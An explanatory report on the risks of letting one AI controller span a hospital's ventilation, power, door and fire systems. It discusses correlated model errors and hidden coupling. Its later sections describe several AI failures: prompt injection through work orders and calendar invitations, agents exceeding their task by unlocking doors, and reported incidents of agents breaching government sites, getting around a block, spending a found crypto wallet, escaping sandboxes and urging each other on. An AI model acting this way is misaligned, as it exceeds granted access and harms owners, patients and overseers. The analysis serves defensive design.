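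An AI could make these comparisons continuously with only read access. Neubauer and colleagues found nine studies of language models for fault detection, six of which used historical data from real buildings. One system reached 89.1% accuracy on office data. Another was nearly perfect on a standard test for air-handling units, but its developers had to retrain it separately for chillers. None of the nine tested a model in a live building, so they can't show how much sooner staff would find a fault.

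Better information about faults can also improve control. Before the spring tests in 2025, the Berkeley team noticed that one of the building's four rooftop cooling units had stopped cooling and another was at half capacity. They entered the new limits by hand. The controller then planned around them by bringing in cold outside air all night before a warm day. This made the afternoon more comfortable but overcooled some rooms.

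Seeing a whole emergency on one screen might be worth more to a hospital than any energy saving. During a fire, the screen could show where the alarm started, which doors had released, which fans had stopped and whether the generators were ready. That might save a few minutes of telephone calls between the lobby, the security desk and the plant room. None of the trials above tested this benefit.

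The screen needs only read access, because staff can still give commands through the separate systems. Integrated smoke control is a reason to share commands, since fans and dampers have to move in the right order, but a fixed and tested program can run that sequence without an AI agent.

### What does separation cost?

Separate domains often need their own servers, cables, spare parts and maintenance contracts. They may also duplicate sensors. A hospital that already has badge readers might buy occupancy sensors for its ventilation because the two systems can't exchange data.

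Much of the cost is engineering time. At Berkeley, each building system had its own interface, so the team wrote separate software to collect data from each one. The first version of the controller took 239 person-days, including 70 for data and preparation. Two later rounds of work took 88 and 27 person-days. At a hypothetical rate of $1,000 a day, the first version would cost $239,000. If the hospital saved $190 on each of 150 hot days a year, it would take more than eight years to recover that cost. A company that installed the same product in many buildings should need less engineering time for each.

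Neubauer and colleagues report that this kind of integration work often costs more than the projected savings. Manufacturers use different names for the same equipment, and the documents are often incomplete. Language models may help more with this work than with control. Under human supervision, one system processed documents from 13 real buildings and improved the coverage and structure of the extracted data by about 30%, without needing access to any equipment.

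Separate systems can also work against each other. During a wildfire near the Berkeley building, staff fully closed the outside-air dampers. The predictive controller had no information about the closure, so it kept planning as if outside air were available and malfunctioned. The team later added a wildfire mode. A one-way signal from the dampers to the controller could have prevented the error, provided the controller's program had a rule for closed dampers.

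Finally, staff have to reconcile several screens. An engineer in the tower might see a fault in "Zone 14" on the fire panel, an open door at "Theatre Corridor East" on the door system, and a stopped fan called "AHU-3-02" on the BMS. All three messages may concern the same corridor. If one system's clock is four minutes slow, the engineer may also misjudge which event came first. A shared display with common names and an accurate clock would solve this problem without giving anyone new permissions.

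### Which gains need shared control?

None of these trials added domains one at a time, so each domain's exact contribution is unknown. The estimates below combine the field results with the tariff examples.

| Domain | Possible gain | Access the AI needs | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | less energy for heating and cooling | write access to set points | about 13% of that energy, or 5% of a typical building's total |
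| Power | electricity at cheaper times | read access to prices and meters, and write access only for equipment such as batteries | $28 to $190 for each 1,000 kWh of cooling moved in the examples |
| Door security | ventilation that follows the number of people present | read access to a count of entries and exits | no separate field estimate |
| Fire alarm | one view of an emergency | read access to alarms and faults | no field estimate, and no obvious energy saving |

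The benefit of door data probably varies a lot between buildings. The Berkeley office's normal rules treated it as occupied from 5 a.m. to 10 p.m. on weekdays, whether or not people were there. A count of people from the door system could shorten those hours. Patients occupy hospital wards all night, so the tower would gain mainly in its clinics and offices. The ventilation controller would need only the count, not people's names or the ability to unlock doors.

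Shared write access has some value beyond batteries and smoke control. It could save staff from having to carry out recommendations in several systems, as it did for Google's operators in one system. It would also change who is responsible for mistakes. Zanetti and colleagues point out that companies that monitor buildings traditionally don't operate the equipment, and take on operational risk once they do. The industry has no clear agreement on who should be liable.

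For the hospital, the measured gains support an AI that can adjust ventilation and read data from the other three domains. The arguments for letting it also command the locks or the fire panel are convenience and benefits that these trials did not measure.

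## How does a shared AI controller make separate systems fail together?

A shared AI controller is one AI system that can send commands to more than one control domain. Even without an intruder, and even when the AI does exactly what its owner asked, it can make the domains fail together by passing one error to all of them, using up a reserve that another domain relies on, or leaving staff out of practice at running the equipment by hand. Giving each domain its own AI agent doesn't fully remove this risk, because language models often make the same mistakes.

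### One fault that reaches every domain

Suppose each of the hospital tower's four domains has its own supervisory system, and each system gives bad commands for one hour in 1,000, or about nine hours a year. (These figures are invented.) If the systems fail independently, ventilation and power both get bad commands at once for only about 30 seconds a year. If one equally reliable AI controls both, and every fault affects both, they both get bad commands for the full nine hours. An AI ten times as reliable would cut that to 53 minutes, still about 100 times as long as with separate systems.

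Each domain on its own would be better off with the more reliable AI, because it would spend a tenth as much time under bad commands. But sharing that AI across domains can still make a joint failure much more likely. This is a bad tradeoff for a hospital that needs all four domains to work during the same few minutes of a fire.

An outage is the milder kind of fault because agents work above the control loops. If the AI crashes or loses its connection to a cloud service, the loops can keep running with their last set points. Security Buzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology* recommends a fallback, such as manual control or a frozen setting, for when a model faults or produces conflicting outputs. A frozen setting is fine for an hour in an office, but it is worse in a clinic if the AI stops at 3 a.m. with the fans turned down for the night, because they will still be turned down when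 patients arrive at eight.

A fallback also needs a trigger, and a wrong input may not provide one. Suppose the AI counts people in the clinics using data from the door system, and one night the count sticks at zero. In the morning the AI keeps the ventilation low, leaves the clinic doors locked and plans to run down the battery because it forecasts little demand. Each command would be sensible in an empty building, and the firewall passes them because the AI has permission to send them. With separate systems, the doors might follow a timetable and the fans a carbon dioxide sensor, so a stuck count would disrupt only one system.

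Updates are another shared cause of failure. If the supplier replaces the underlying model overnight, the AI's behaviour may change in every domain at once, and in every other building that uses the service. Beta factors for dampers or valves don't cover this risk.

### Spending another domain's reserve

A shared controller can cause trouble even when nothing has broken. The following example is illustrative and doesn't describe a real accident.

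The tower has a 400 kWh battery. To limit wear, the power engineer lets the AI discharge it only to 30%. The fire engineer has calculated that the smoke fans draw 100 kW and must run for two hours.

- Energy left in the battery at 30%: 400 × 0.30 = 120 kWh
- Energy the fans need: 100 × 2 = 200 kWh
- Shortfall: 200 − 120 = 80 kWh

If a fire cuts the mains at that moment and the fans have no other supply, they stop after 72 minutes. The battery and every fan setting are within their limits. Both engineers did their jobs correctly, but nobody wrote a rule connecting the battery to the fan settings.

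The shortfall is likely if the AI's objective is to minimise the electricity bill. At the prices in the earlier cooling example ($0.30 per kWh in the afternoon and $0.10 at night), using the 280 kWh stored above the 30% limit saves about $56 a day, ignoring losses, so the AI would drain the battery to that limit every expensive afternoon. Before the hospital installed the AI, staff may have left the battery nearly full most of the time, which gave the fans an undocumented reserve.

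A 50% limit would reserve 200 kWh for the fans and reduce the savings by about $16 a day. The optimizer would stay within that limit as reliably as the old one, but someone has to know that the old limit needs changing.

Rules on emergency power supplies prevent this particular accident. The US electrical code requires an emergency supply to have enough capacity for all the emergency equipment that must run at the same time. Owners may also use that supply to reduce peak demand, but only if the emergency circuits are still guaranteed enough power, for instance because other equipment disconnects automatically. The International Building Code also requires standby power for smoke control. In a tower that follows these rules, the fans have a generator or a battery reserve that the AI can't use to save money.

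The rules protect only the reserves that the rule-writers thought of. The tank of chilled water from the earlier example is also a reserve, but no code mentions it. A cautious operator might keep some water back on a hot day in case a chiller breaks down. An AI that minimises cost would plan to empty the tank by the end of the afternoon, since chilling water that isn't used wastes money. If a chiller then fails at 4 p.m., the operating theatres warm up sooner than they would have if an operator had kept some water back.

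### Separate agents, same mistakes

The hospital could give each domain its own agent, or have a second agent check the first one's commands. Either arrangement protects the tower only to the extent that the agents fail on different occasions. Decades ago, software engineers hoped for similar protection from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. Two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. Swedish railways also used pairs of programs, and turned the signals red if the two disagreed.

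In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

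Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs written by students at different universities also shared failures. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0.

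Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and they concluded only that N-version systems might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that the method fails. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

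#### The same experiment with AI

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI instead of students. It used the same specification, with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

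Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in programs from several companies' models and in all three languages.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, which averaged 131 failures per million tests, compared with 387 for single programs. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this strong evidence for using the method with coding agents.

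The average doesn't show which mistakes voting removed. The groups that failed did so about 416 times each on average, and none failed more than 419 times, whereas the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Voting therefore removed the mistakes that only one program made but left the shared mistake almost untouched. In a hospital, then, three agents can outvote one agent's odd command, but not a misreading that two of them share.

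#### How often do models err together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined shared errors on questions instead of programs, and found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

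*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. The real gap is probably smaller, because the human figure comes from earlier research and a surprising event pushes any sensible forecaster's error in the same direction. GPT-4o is also an old model.

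The most useful study for someone choosing a checker is Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. It covers 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

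In one version of the test, which used the models' internal signals instead of their written answers, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies those correlations to an invented case in which the hospital's first agent wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, such as "the smoke damper is open" when it is shut.

| Second agent | Both accept the false claim | First agent's errors that the second catches |
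|---|---|---|
| 10% error rate, fully independent | 1.0% | 90% |
| 10% error rate, different family | 3.3% | 67% |
| 10% error rate, same family | 4.2% | 58% |
| 5% error rate, same family | 2.9% | 71% |

A second agent is well worth having in every row, but no realistic one comes close to the 90% achieved by an independent checker. A more accurate agent from the same family does slightly better than a different brand with the same error rate. This fits the real data, in which Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families changed the rate of shared errors by about one percentage point or less, and did not always reduce it.

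The hospital can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer by asking each agent in one question whether the damper is open and in another whether it is shut. An agent that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. In written answers, this check revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, after correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It missed the rest because both models were wrong in the same way and their answers to the two questions were consistent.

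These studies apply well to a second agent that checks the first, since both agents answer the same question. They probably overstate the danger for agents that run different domains. The ventilation and power agents mostly read different data, and a shared weakness disables both only if one event triggers it in both. A work order that says "east riser isolated" could do that if the model takes "isolated" to mean that the riser's pipes and cables are protected, when the technician meant they are shut off. So separate agents are better than one, but an analyst shouldn't multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

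### One tool that writes both programs

The hospital might keep AI away from its live equipment but still use it to write the programs that run there. Engineers can test a fixed program before they load it, which seems safer, but if the same AI tool writes both the normal control program and the safety program, the same mistake can end up in both.

Suppose the design document for the tower's boiler gives a pressure limit of 10 bar without stating whether this includes atmospheric pressure, which is about 1 bar. If the tool misinterprets the limit, the burner control and the pressure cut-out will both act 1 bar too late, even if they run on separate controllers. Two human teams could make the same mistake, as the students did, but one of them might ask the designer which was meant.

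Switching tools or languages for the second program may not help much. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which each program had failed at least once. Among the pairs written with different coding tools, 87 of 158 had failed exactly the same tests, as had 81 of 146 pairs in different languages. These programs were all written to one specification of one problem, so the proportions may not hold for boilers, but using a different tool or language is weak evidence that two programs will fail independently.

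Testing has the same weakness if the tool also writes the tests. If it misread the limit as 1 bar too high, it would check that the cut-out acts at that pressure, and the test would pass. Knight and Leveson raised a similar objection to the then-popular shortcut of running two programs on many inputs and assuming that matching answers were right. It is better for someone who hasn't seen the program to work out the expected results from the hazard itself, in this case from the pressure the boiler can withstand.

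Maintenance may be the larger risk, because it continues for decades. A tool with access to both programs could alter a shutdown limit to match a change it had just made to the burner control. The simplest protection is to let the AI edit only the control program, since most of the work is there.

### Tests of agents on physical tasks

How often agents fail matters as much as whether they fail together. In tests by He and Jazizadeh, a household agent failed about one in seven device-control tasks. Two later projects put checks around the model, but both ran only in simulation.

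In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had agents manage a simulated wheat crop for 241 days. Each day, simple programs reported on the weather, soil and nutrients. One language-model agent combined the reports and looked for conflicts, a second proposed an action such as watering, and a third could raise or lower the amount. A fixed program then checked that the action was within set limits, and a fourth agent reviewed the results later.

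The agents did about as well as a reinforcement-learning controller trained on one location's weather when both were tested in those conditions. When the researchers changed the place, year and soil, the agents did substantially better than the controller and used only a fraction of the water and fertiliser. This is an advantage for buildings too, where a controller trained on one winter or one tenant's habits may work badly with the next.

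All four agents ran on the same model, so the third agent may well share the blind spots of the agent it reviews, although Kaushik and colleagues describe its review as independent verification. The fixed program at the end is more independent, but it can catch only actions outside its limits. In the battery example, such a check would have allowed a discharge to 30%.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested agents on a harder job, which was to recover from faults in two simulated pieces of chemical equipment, a mixing unit and a stirred reactor. The system works in steps:

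1. A monitoring program detects a fault, and a planning agent looks for a way back to a safe or normal state.
2. Another agent turns the plan into commands or new set points.
3. The system tries them on a simulated copy of the plant.
4. A fixed program checks the result against the plant's interlocks and operating limits, and sends a rejected plan back to the agents with an explanation.
5. If the agents find no acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system takes over.

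The agents, running on two small, older models (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini), produced valid recovery plans quickly enough for both processes. Since the safety system doesn't depend on the language model, an agent's mistake wastes time but shouldn't cause an accident by itself.

The agents and the simulation share a digital description of the plant. If the description shows a valve on the wrong pipe, the planner could propose a bad move and the simulation could approve it. Any building with an AI that tests its own commands against a model has this problem, and the obvious remedy is to occasionally compare the model with the actual pipes.

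Neither project gives a failure rate for real equipment. Simulated valves stick only if someone programs them to, and no agent in either test had to run two domains with conflicting needs. For now, a hospital has no measured fault rate for a shared controller, so the rate in the nine-hour example is invented.

### Running the tower by hand

When a controller fails, people have to take over, and automation tends to make them worse at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators lose their skills because the machine does the routine work, and then have to step in when conditions are most difficult. If a ventilation operator used to change set points 1,000 times a year and an AI now makes 98% of those changes, the operator has 20 chances a year to practise, most of them during unusual events.

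A shared controller adds a staffing problem. If the ventilation system alone fails, the night engineer can go to the plant room and run the fans by hand while the other three domains carry on. If one AI supervises all four domains and it fails, the engineer may have to look after all of them at once.

An often-cited figure is that only 15% could keep running by hand for more than 48 hours. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report on AI-enabled attacks, helped spread it. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, reports that the coalition took the figure from a survey by the SANS Institute, which sells security training. SANS (2026) had presented that survey a week earlier.

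Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that the survey asked 696 people whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. It didn't ask about AI. Of the respondents, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said "partially" and 40% didn't know. These answers show that few people were confident, not that 85% of plants would stop. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, describes the respondents as industrial security professionals. Some of them may never have run the equipment, which could explain many of the "don't know" answers.

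In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual way during a cyber incident. Having such a plan is much easier than running full production manually for two days, so the two figures aren't comparable and don't show a decline.

The survey shows that manual operation was already a doubtful fallback before AI agents had taken over much of the work. Of the respondents, 68% expected that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk, and 58% expected to be unable to operate within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared. An owner who buys a single AI service to cover every domain adds to this dependence on suppliers.

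The usual remedy is practice. Hinton reports that 46% of organisations that test their plans every year and include control systems in them expect to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% overall. These figures are the organisations' own estimates, and the exercises may not explain the whole difference, because well-run companies may also take more of other precautions. Still, a hospital that switched the AI off for one planned shift a month would find out whether its staff can manage without it. On some of those shifts, it should switch off the AI in all domains together, because a shared controller would fail in all of them at once.

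### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known general account of accidents like these in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some systems will occasionally have serious accidents, however carefully people run them, because they are both tightly coupled and made of parts that interact in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, there are few substitutes if something is missing, and staff can't pause the process to think.

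Perrow's example is a heater that warms a gas tank and also draws excess heat away from a chemical reactor. Sharing the heater saves energy, but if it fails, the tank gets too cold while the reactor gets too hot, and an operator may not realise that the two alarms have the same cause.

A shared AI controller can create connections between a building's systems that appear on no drawing. For example, the afternoon electricity price can affect the smoke fans through the battery. The controller can also remove slack, because much of the saving comes from cutting it. A program that minimises cost treats a full battery, an unused tank of cold water and an engineer with time to spare as waste.

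A well-known weakness of Perrow's theory is that he placed industries on his chart by judgement and offered no way to measure coupling, which makes the theory hard to disprove. A hospital tower is also far less tightly coupled than a nuclear reactor, since most wards can stay warm or cool enough for a while with the fans off. The theory is more useful for finding where trouble might occur than for predicting how often it will.

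A good argument for a shared controller is that separate controllers cause conflicts of their own, because none of them receives information about what the others are doing. During the wildfire near the Berkeley office, for example, a joint controller could have detected that staff had closed the dampers. Like Perrow, Vyas and colleagues observe that small disturbances can spread through tightly coupled plants, but they see this as a reason to give an agent information about the whole plant.

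The battery example also supports the reply. An AI with data on the smoke fans' energy needs could keep 200 kWh in reserve on a normal day and more while a generator was out for repair. Two engineers who each used a fixed limit without consulting each other would do neither.

But the AI can prevent only the conflicts that someone has described to it or that it can work out from its data, and it may create others that nobody has thought of. Perrow saw a related dilemma in managing such plants. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone acts quickly and in the right order, while unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise. A shared AI controller provides central control but leaves people on the spot less freedom to improvise.

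A one-way signal would be enough for the battery, as with the Berkeley dampers. The fire system could send the power controller the amount of energy its fans need, and the power controller could keep that much in reserve.

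## How can an AI agent carry commands or access between domains?

An AI agent with credentials for two systems can connect them even if they share no network link, because it can act in one on something it read in the other. Someone whose only permission is to write maintenance notes might then be able to unlock a door through the agent. Even without an attacker, an agent can cross between domains by using a permission for something outside its task or by finding a password that nobody gave it.

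### A connection that isn't on the network diagram

Suppose the hospital tower's ventilation and door systems are on separate networks, and a firewall blocks all traffic between them. The hospital buys an agent, gives it an account on each system, and lets it read work orders so it can look up past repairs.

A contractor repairs a damper near the operating theatres. In the work order, he adds that the corridor door should stay unlocked overnight.

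1. A nurse reports a stuffy theatre, and the agent reads the work order while looking for the cause.
2. The agent treats the sentence about the door as part of the job and sends an unlock command from its own account.
3. The door system checks the account, finds that it is valid, and releases the lock.

Nothing passed from the ventilation network to the door network, so the firewall had nothing to block. The contractor never had an account on the door system, and only the agent's account appears in the door log. The door opens whether he was planning a theft or wrote the note two weeks earlier for a colleague with a trolley.

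Anyone who can write something the agent reads therefore has weak write access to everything the agent controls, weak because the agent might not act on the text. A data diode that only let data out of the ventilation network wouldn't help here, because the work order would still reach the agent, and the agent would send the command over its own connection to the doors.

The number of such paths grows quickly when one agent controls several domains. Suppose people write text for the agents in six places, two for each of three domains: work orders and manuals for ventilation, visitor bookings and incident reports for the doors, and tariff notices and supplier emails for power. If each domain has a separate agent that reads only that domain's two sources, there are six paths from a text to a command, and none of them crosses between domains. A single agent that reads all six sources and controls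 all three domains creates 18 paths, 12 of which cross between domains.

### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before AI agents. In the 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

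Customers could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer gave the name of the billing file for the debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

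The customer wasn't allowed to access the billing file, and compiling didn't require it. But the compiler had permissions from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. A program like this, which misuses its legitimate authority because of someone else's request, is called a confused deputy.

In the tower, the agent is the deputy. The hospital gives it authority over the door, but the contractor makes the request. The door system checks only whether the agent may unlock the door, not who asked the agent to.

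Hardy's account of how the fault arose also applies to buildings. The compiler's code for writing the debugging file was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler a new permission. Finding the problem would have meant checking every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, a hospital could run a ventilation agent safely for a year and then give it an account for the doors. From that day, every work order, manual and email the agent reads could affect the locks, although nobody has changed those documents.

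Tymshare first tried to fix this by letting the compiler choose which of its two permissions to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to send the permission with each request, an idea relevant to limiting AI agents.

An agent is easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler. The customer had to know the exact name of the billing file, and the compiler could do only one thing with it. An agent accepts ordinary language and can respond with any of its tools. Semgrep's blog post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates". Semgrep sells code-security software, so it has a commercial interest in that prediction, but the comparison with Hardy's compiler is sound.

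### Why a language model can mistake data for an instruction

The theatre's damper controller can't make the agent's mistake, because it treats any input from the temperature sensor as a number and only does arithmetic with it. A false reading can make the controller open the damper too far, but no reading can become a command to a lock.

A language model has no such fixed division between commands and data. Before each step, the software around the model combines the hospital's standing rules, the nurse's request and the material the agent has looked up into one long text, and the model generates its next words from all of it. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the hospital's rules priority. This usually works, but the model has learned the priority from examples and applies it less reliably than a separate program that checks every command.

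In a prompt injection, an AI model mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction and follows it. Researchers have also hidden instructions in images and sound recordings, so an agent that watches security cameras or listens to voice messages has more ways to receive them.

Databases once had a similar weakness, because a name typed into a web form could contain a database command. Programmers learned to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never interprets the name as a command. That solution is hard to copy for agents, because a useful agent has to act on some of the instructions it reads. For example, the hospital wants the agent to book the technician when it reads "Replace the filter on the third floor before Friday" in a work order.

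The agent therefore has to judge whether the person who wrote a request had the right to make it. The contractor may ask for a filter but not for a door to be unlocked. The text often doesn't show which requests are allowed, and a forger can put any name on a note.

### The calendar invitation

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) is the clearest demonstration with physical equipment. It tested three versions of Google's Gemini assistant: the website, the phone app and Google Assistant. The assistant could read a user's email and calendar, and the phone app could also control connected devices at home.

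The researchers played both attacker and victim, using only their own accounts. They sent a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title, then, as the victim, asked the assistant about their upcoming events. The assistant read the title along with the rest of the calendar. Later in the same conversation, it switched on a boiler, opened the windows or turned on the lights, which the user had not asked it to do.

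The attacker needed an ordinary laptop and the victim's email address, but no special knowledge of AI. Some users set their calendars to accept invitations only from people they know, which would stop a stranger but not a colleague or a former partner.

Google had already tried to keep the parts of the assistant separate. One model coordinated specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for home devices. Each agent kept its working text private, and only the coordinator could start another agent. But the calendar agent had to report its results, including the invitation's title, to the coordinator. A hospital that buys a separate agent for each domain could have the same weakness if one coordinator reads all their reports and can give work to any of them.

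Nassi and colleagues describe 14 scenarios, including deleting calendar entries, leaking emails and streaming video of the user. They didn't run all of them; they took a disinformation scenario from earlier work and inferred that an email could spread itself from user to user because a related attack had worked. They rated 10 of the 14 (71%, though the paper says 73%) as high risk or worse. Opening the windows got the top rating because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the occupant.

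In the paper, "very likely" means that an attack is easy to carry out, based on the researchers' scores for factors such as equipment and expertise. The rating doesn't measure how often the attack occurs or succeeds. The paper offers videos of the attacks as evidence and gives no success rates.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025 and, at its request, gave it 90 days to respond. Google made the assistant ask users to confirm more of its sensitive actions, tightened its handling of suspicious links, and improved its filters for malicious instructions. It introduced these defences before the paper came out, and says it tested them by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed them.

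The attacks therefore probably no longer work in the form that Nassi and colleagues used, and the models they tested are long out of date. The study still shows that a person with no access to someone's home devices could operate them through an assistant that had access to both the calendar and the home.

The problem would be worse with a building agent that monitors a hospital all night, because it would read each new work order as it arrived, perhaps with nobody watching. The home assistant read the invitation only when its user asked about the calendar. Nassi and colleagues expected attacks on systems that process incoming messages automatically, since such attacks don't require the victim to do anything.

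### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also cross between domains without anyone having planted an instruction. Its accounts and tools nearly always give it more access than it needs for the task it was asked to do.

Suppose the night engineer tells the agent to cool theatre 3 to 20 °C by 7 a.m., but the damper is stuck. The agent lowers the set point and speeds up the fan, and neither works. The corridor outside is cooler, so the agent unlocks the theatre door and holds it open. It has an account on the door system, so nothing blocks the command. The room cools, but the theatre staff need the door closed to keep the air clean.

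A model might take this kind of step because its training rewarded finishing tasks and rarely rewarded stopping to report failure. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents did comparable things with software. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October. They occurred between January and 6 October 2026, most of them in May or June, and OpenAI often took months to discover or disclose them.

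#### The Australian Medicare portal

The best-known case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into Medicare's statistics portal and opened public and non-public files. The portal held health spending totals, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI told Compton that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, 2026).

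Most reports date the breach to June, though AsiaOne gives 18 July. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 or 24 September, depending on the time zone. He said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he also said that nobody believed "at this stage" that the agent had reached personal information. Australian investigations were still under way at that point.

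The damage seems to have been small. The breach matters here because the agent got into files it had no permission to open, and the organisation that owned them didn't publicly explain this until months later.

#### Found passwords and somebody else's money

In a separate case that OpenAI classed as critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that the company hasn't named. The site blocked the model's first request, but the model got around the block. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in the model's written reasoning before it went ahead.

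Another model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a test. The testers hadn't given it the wallet. According to Forlini, the model's reasoning was that the details were public and the funds "effectively abandoned". This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

Hospitals, too, leave passwords exposed in places such as old work orders, scanned manuals and contractors' spreadsheets. If the tower's agent has no account on the power system but finds a password for it, the hospital's decision not to connect the two may no longer keep them separate. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, OpenAI had reported misused credentials in an earlier group of six incidents, all with unreleased models in training or evaluation.

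The other incident that OpenAI called critical most resembles the situation in a building. A model that was looking up public data went on to access and change live internal systems. Changing a running system can stop it from working, whereas reading or copying data, as happened in most of the other cases, rarely does.

Some of the reported behaviour was much milder, so not every reported incident should be treated as a break-in. Agents read public information on two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites, and OpenAI found no sign that they had used the agency's credentials or altered anything. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a crude attack on an Education Department website. The attack failed, and the department found no effect on its systems (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

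#### Isolated agents that found a shared service

The largest incident, and the one most relevant to separation, happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many of the agents should have had no contact with each other or the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, without direction from any person, got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

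The sandboxes were separate, but they all used one internal service to install software. Agents used that service to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. In terms of the boiler example, the service was a shared part that the designers hadn't accounted for.

The first message appeared on 12 May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant it was. They rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

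Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. The test contained 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly concluded that the grading required more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days with no effect on their scores. An agent running a building could also face an impossible task if a stuck damper left it no legitimate way to reach its target.

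Agents also took on goals from one another. One agent paused because its next action looked unauthorised, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection without an attacker, since the text came from another agent pursuing its own task. If the tower's ventilation agent can message the door agent, an urgent request could override the door agent's caution.

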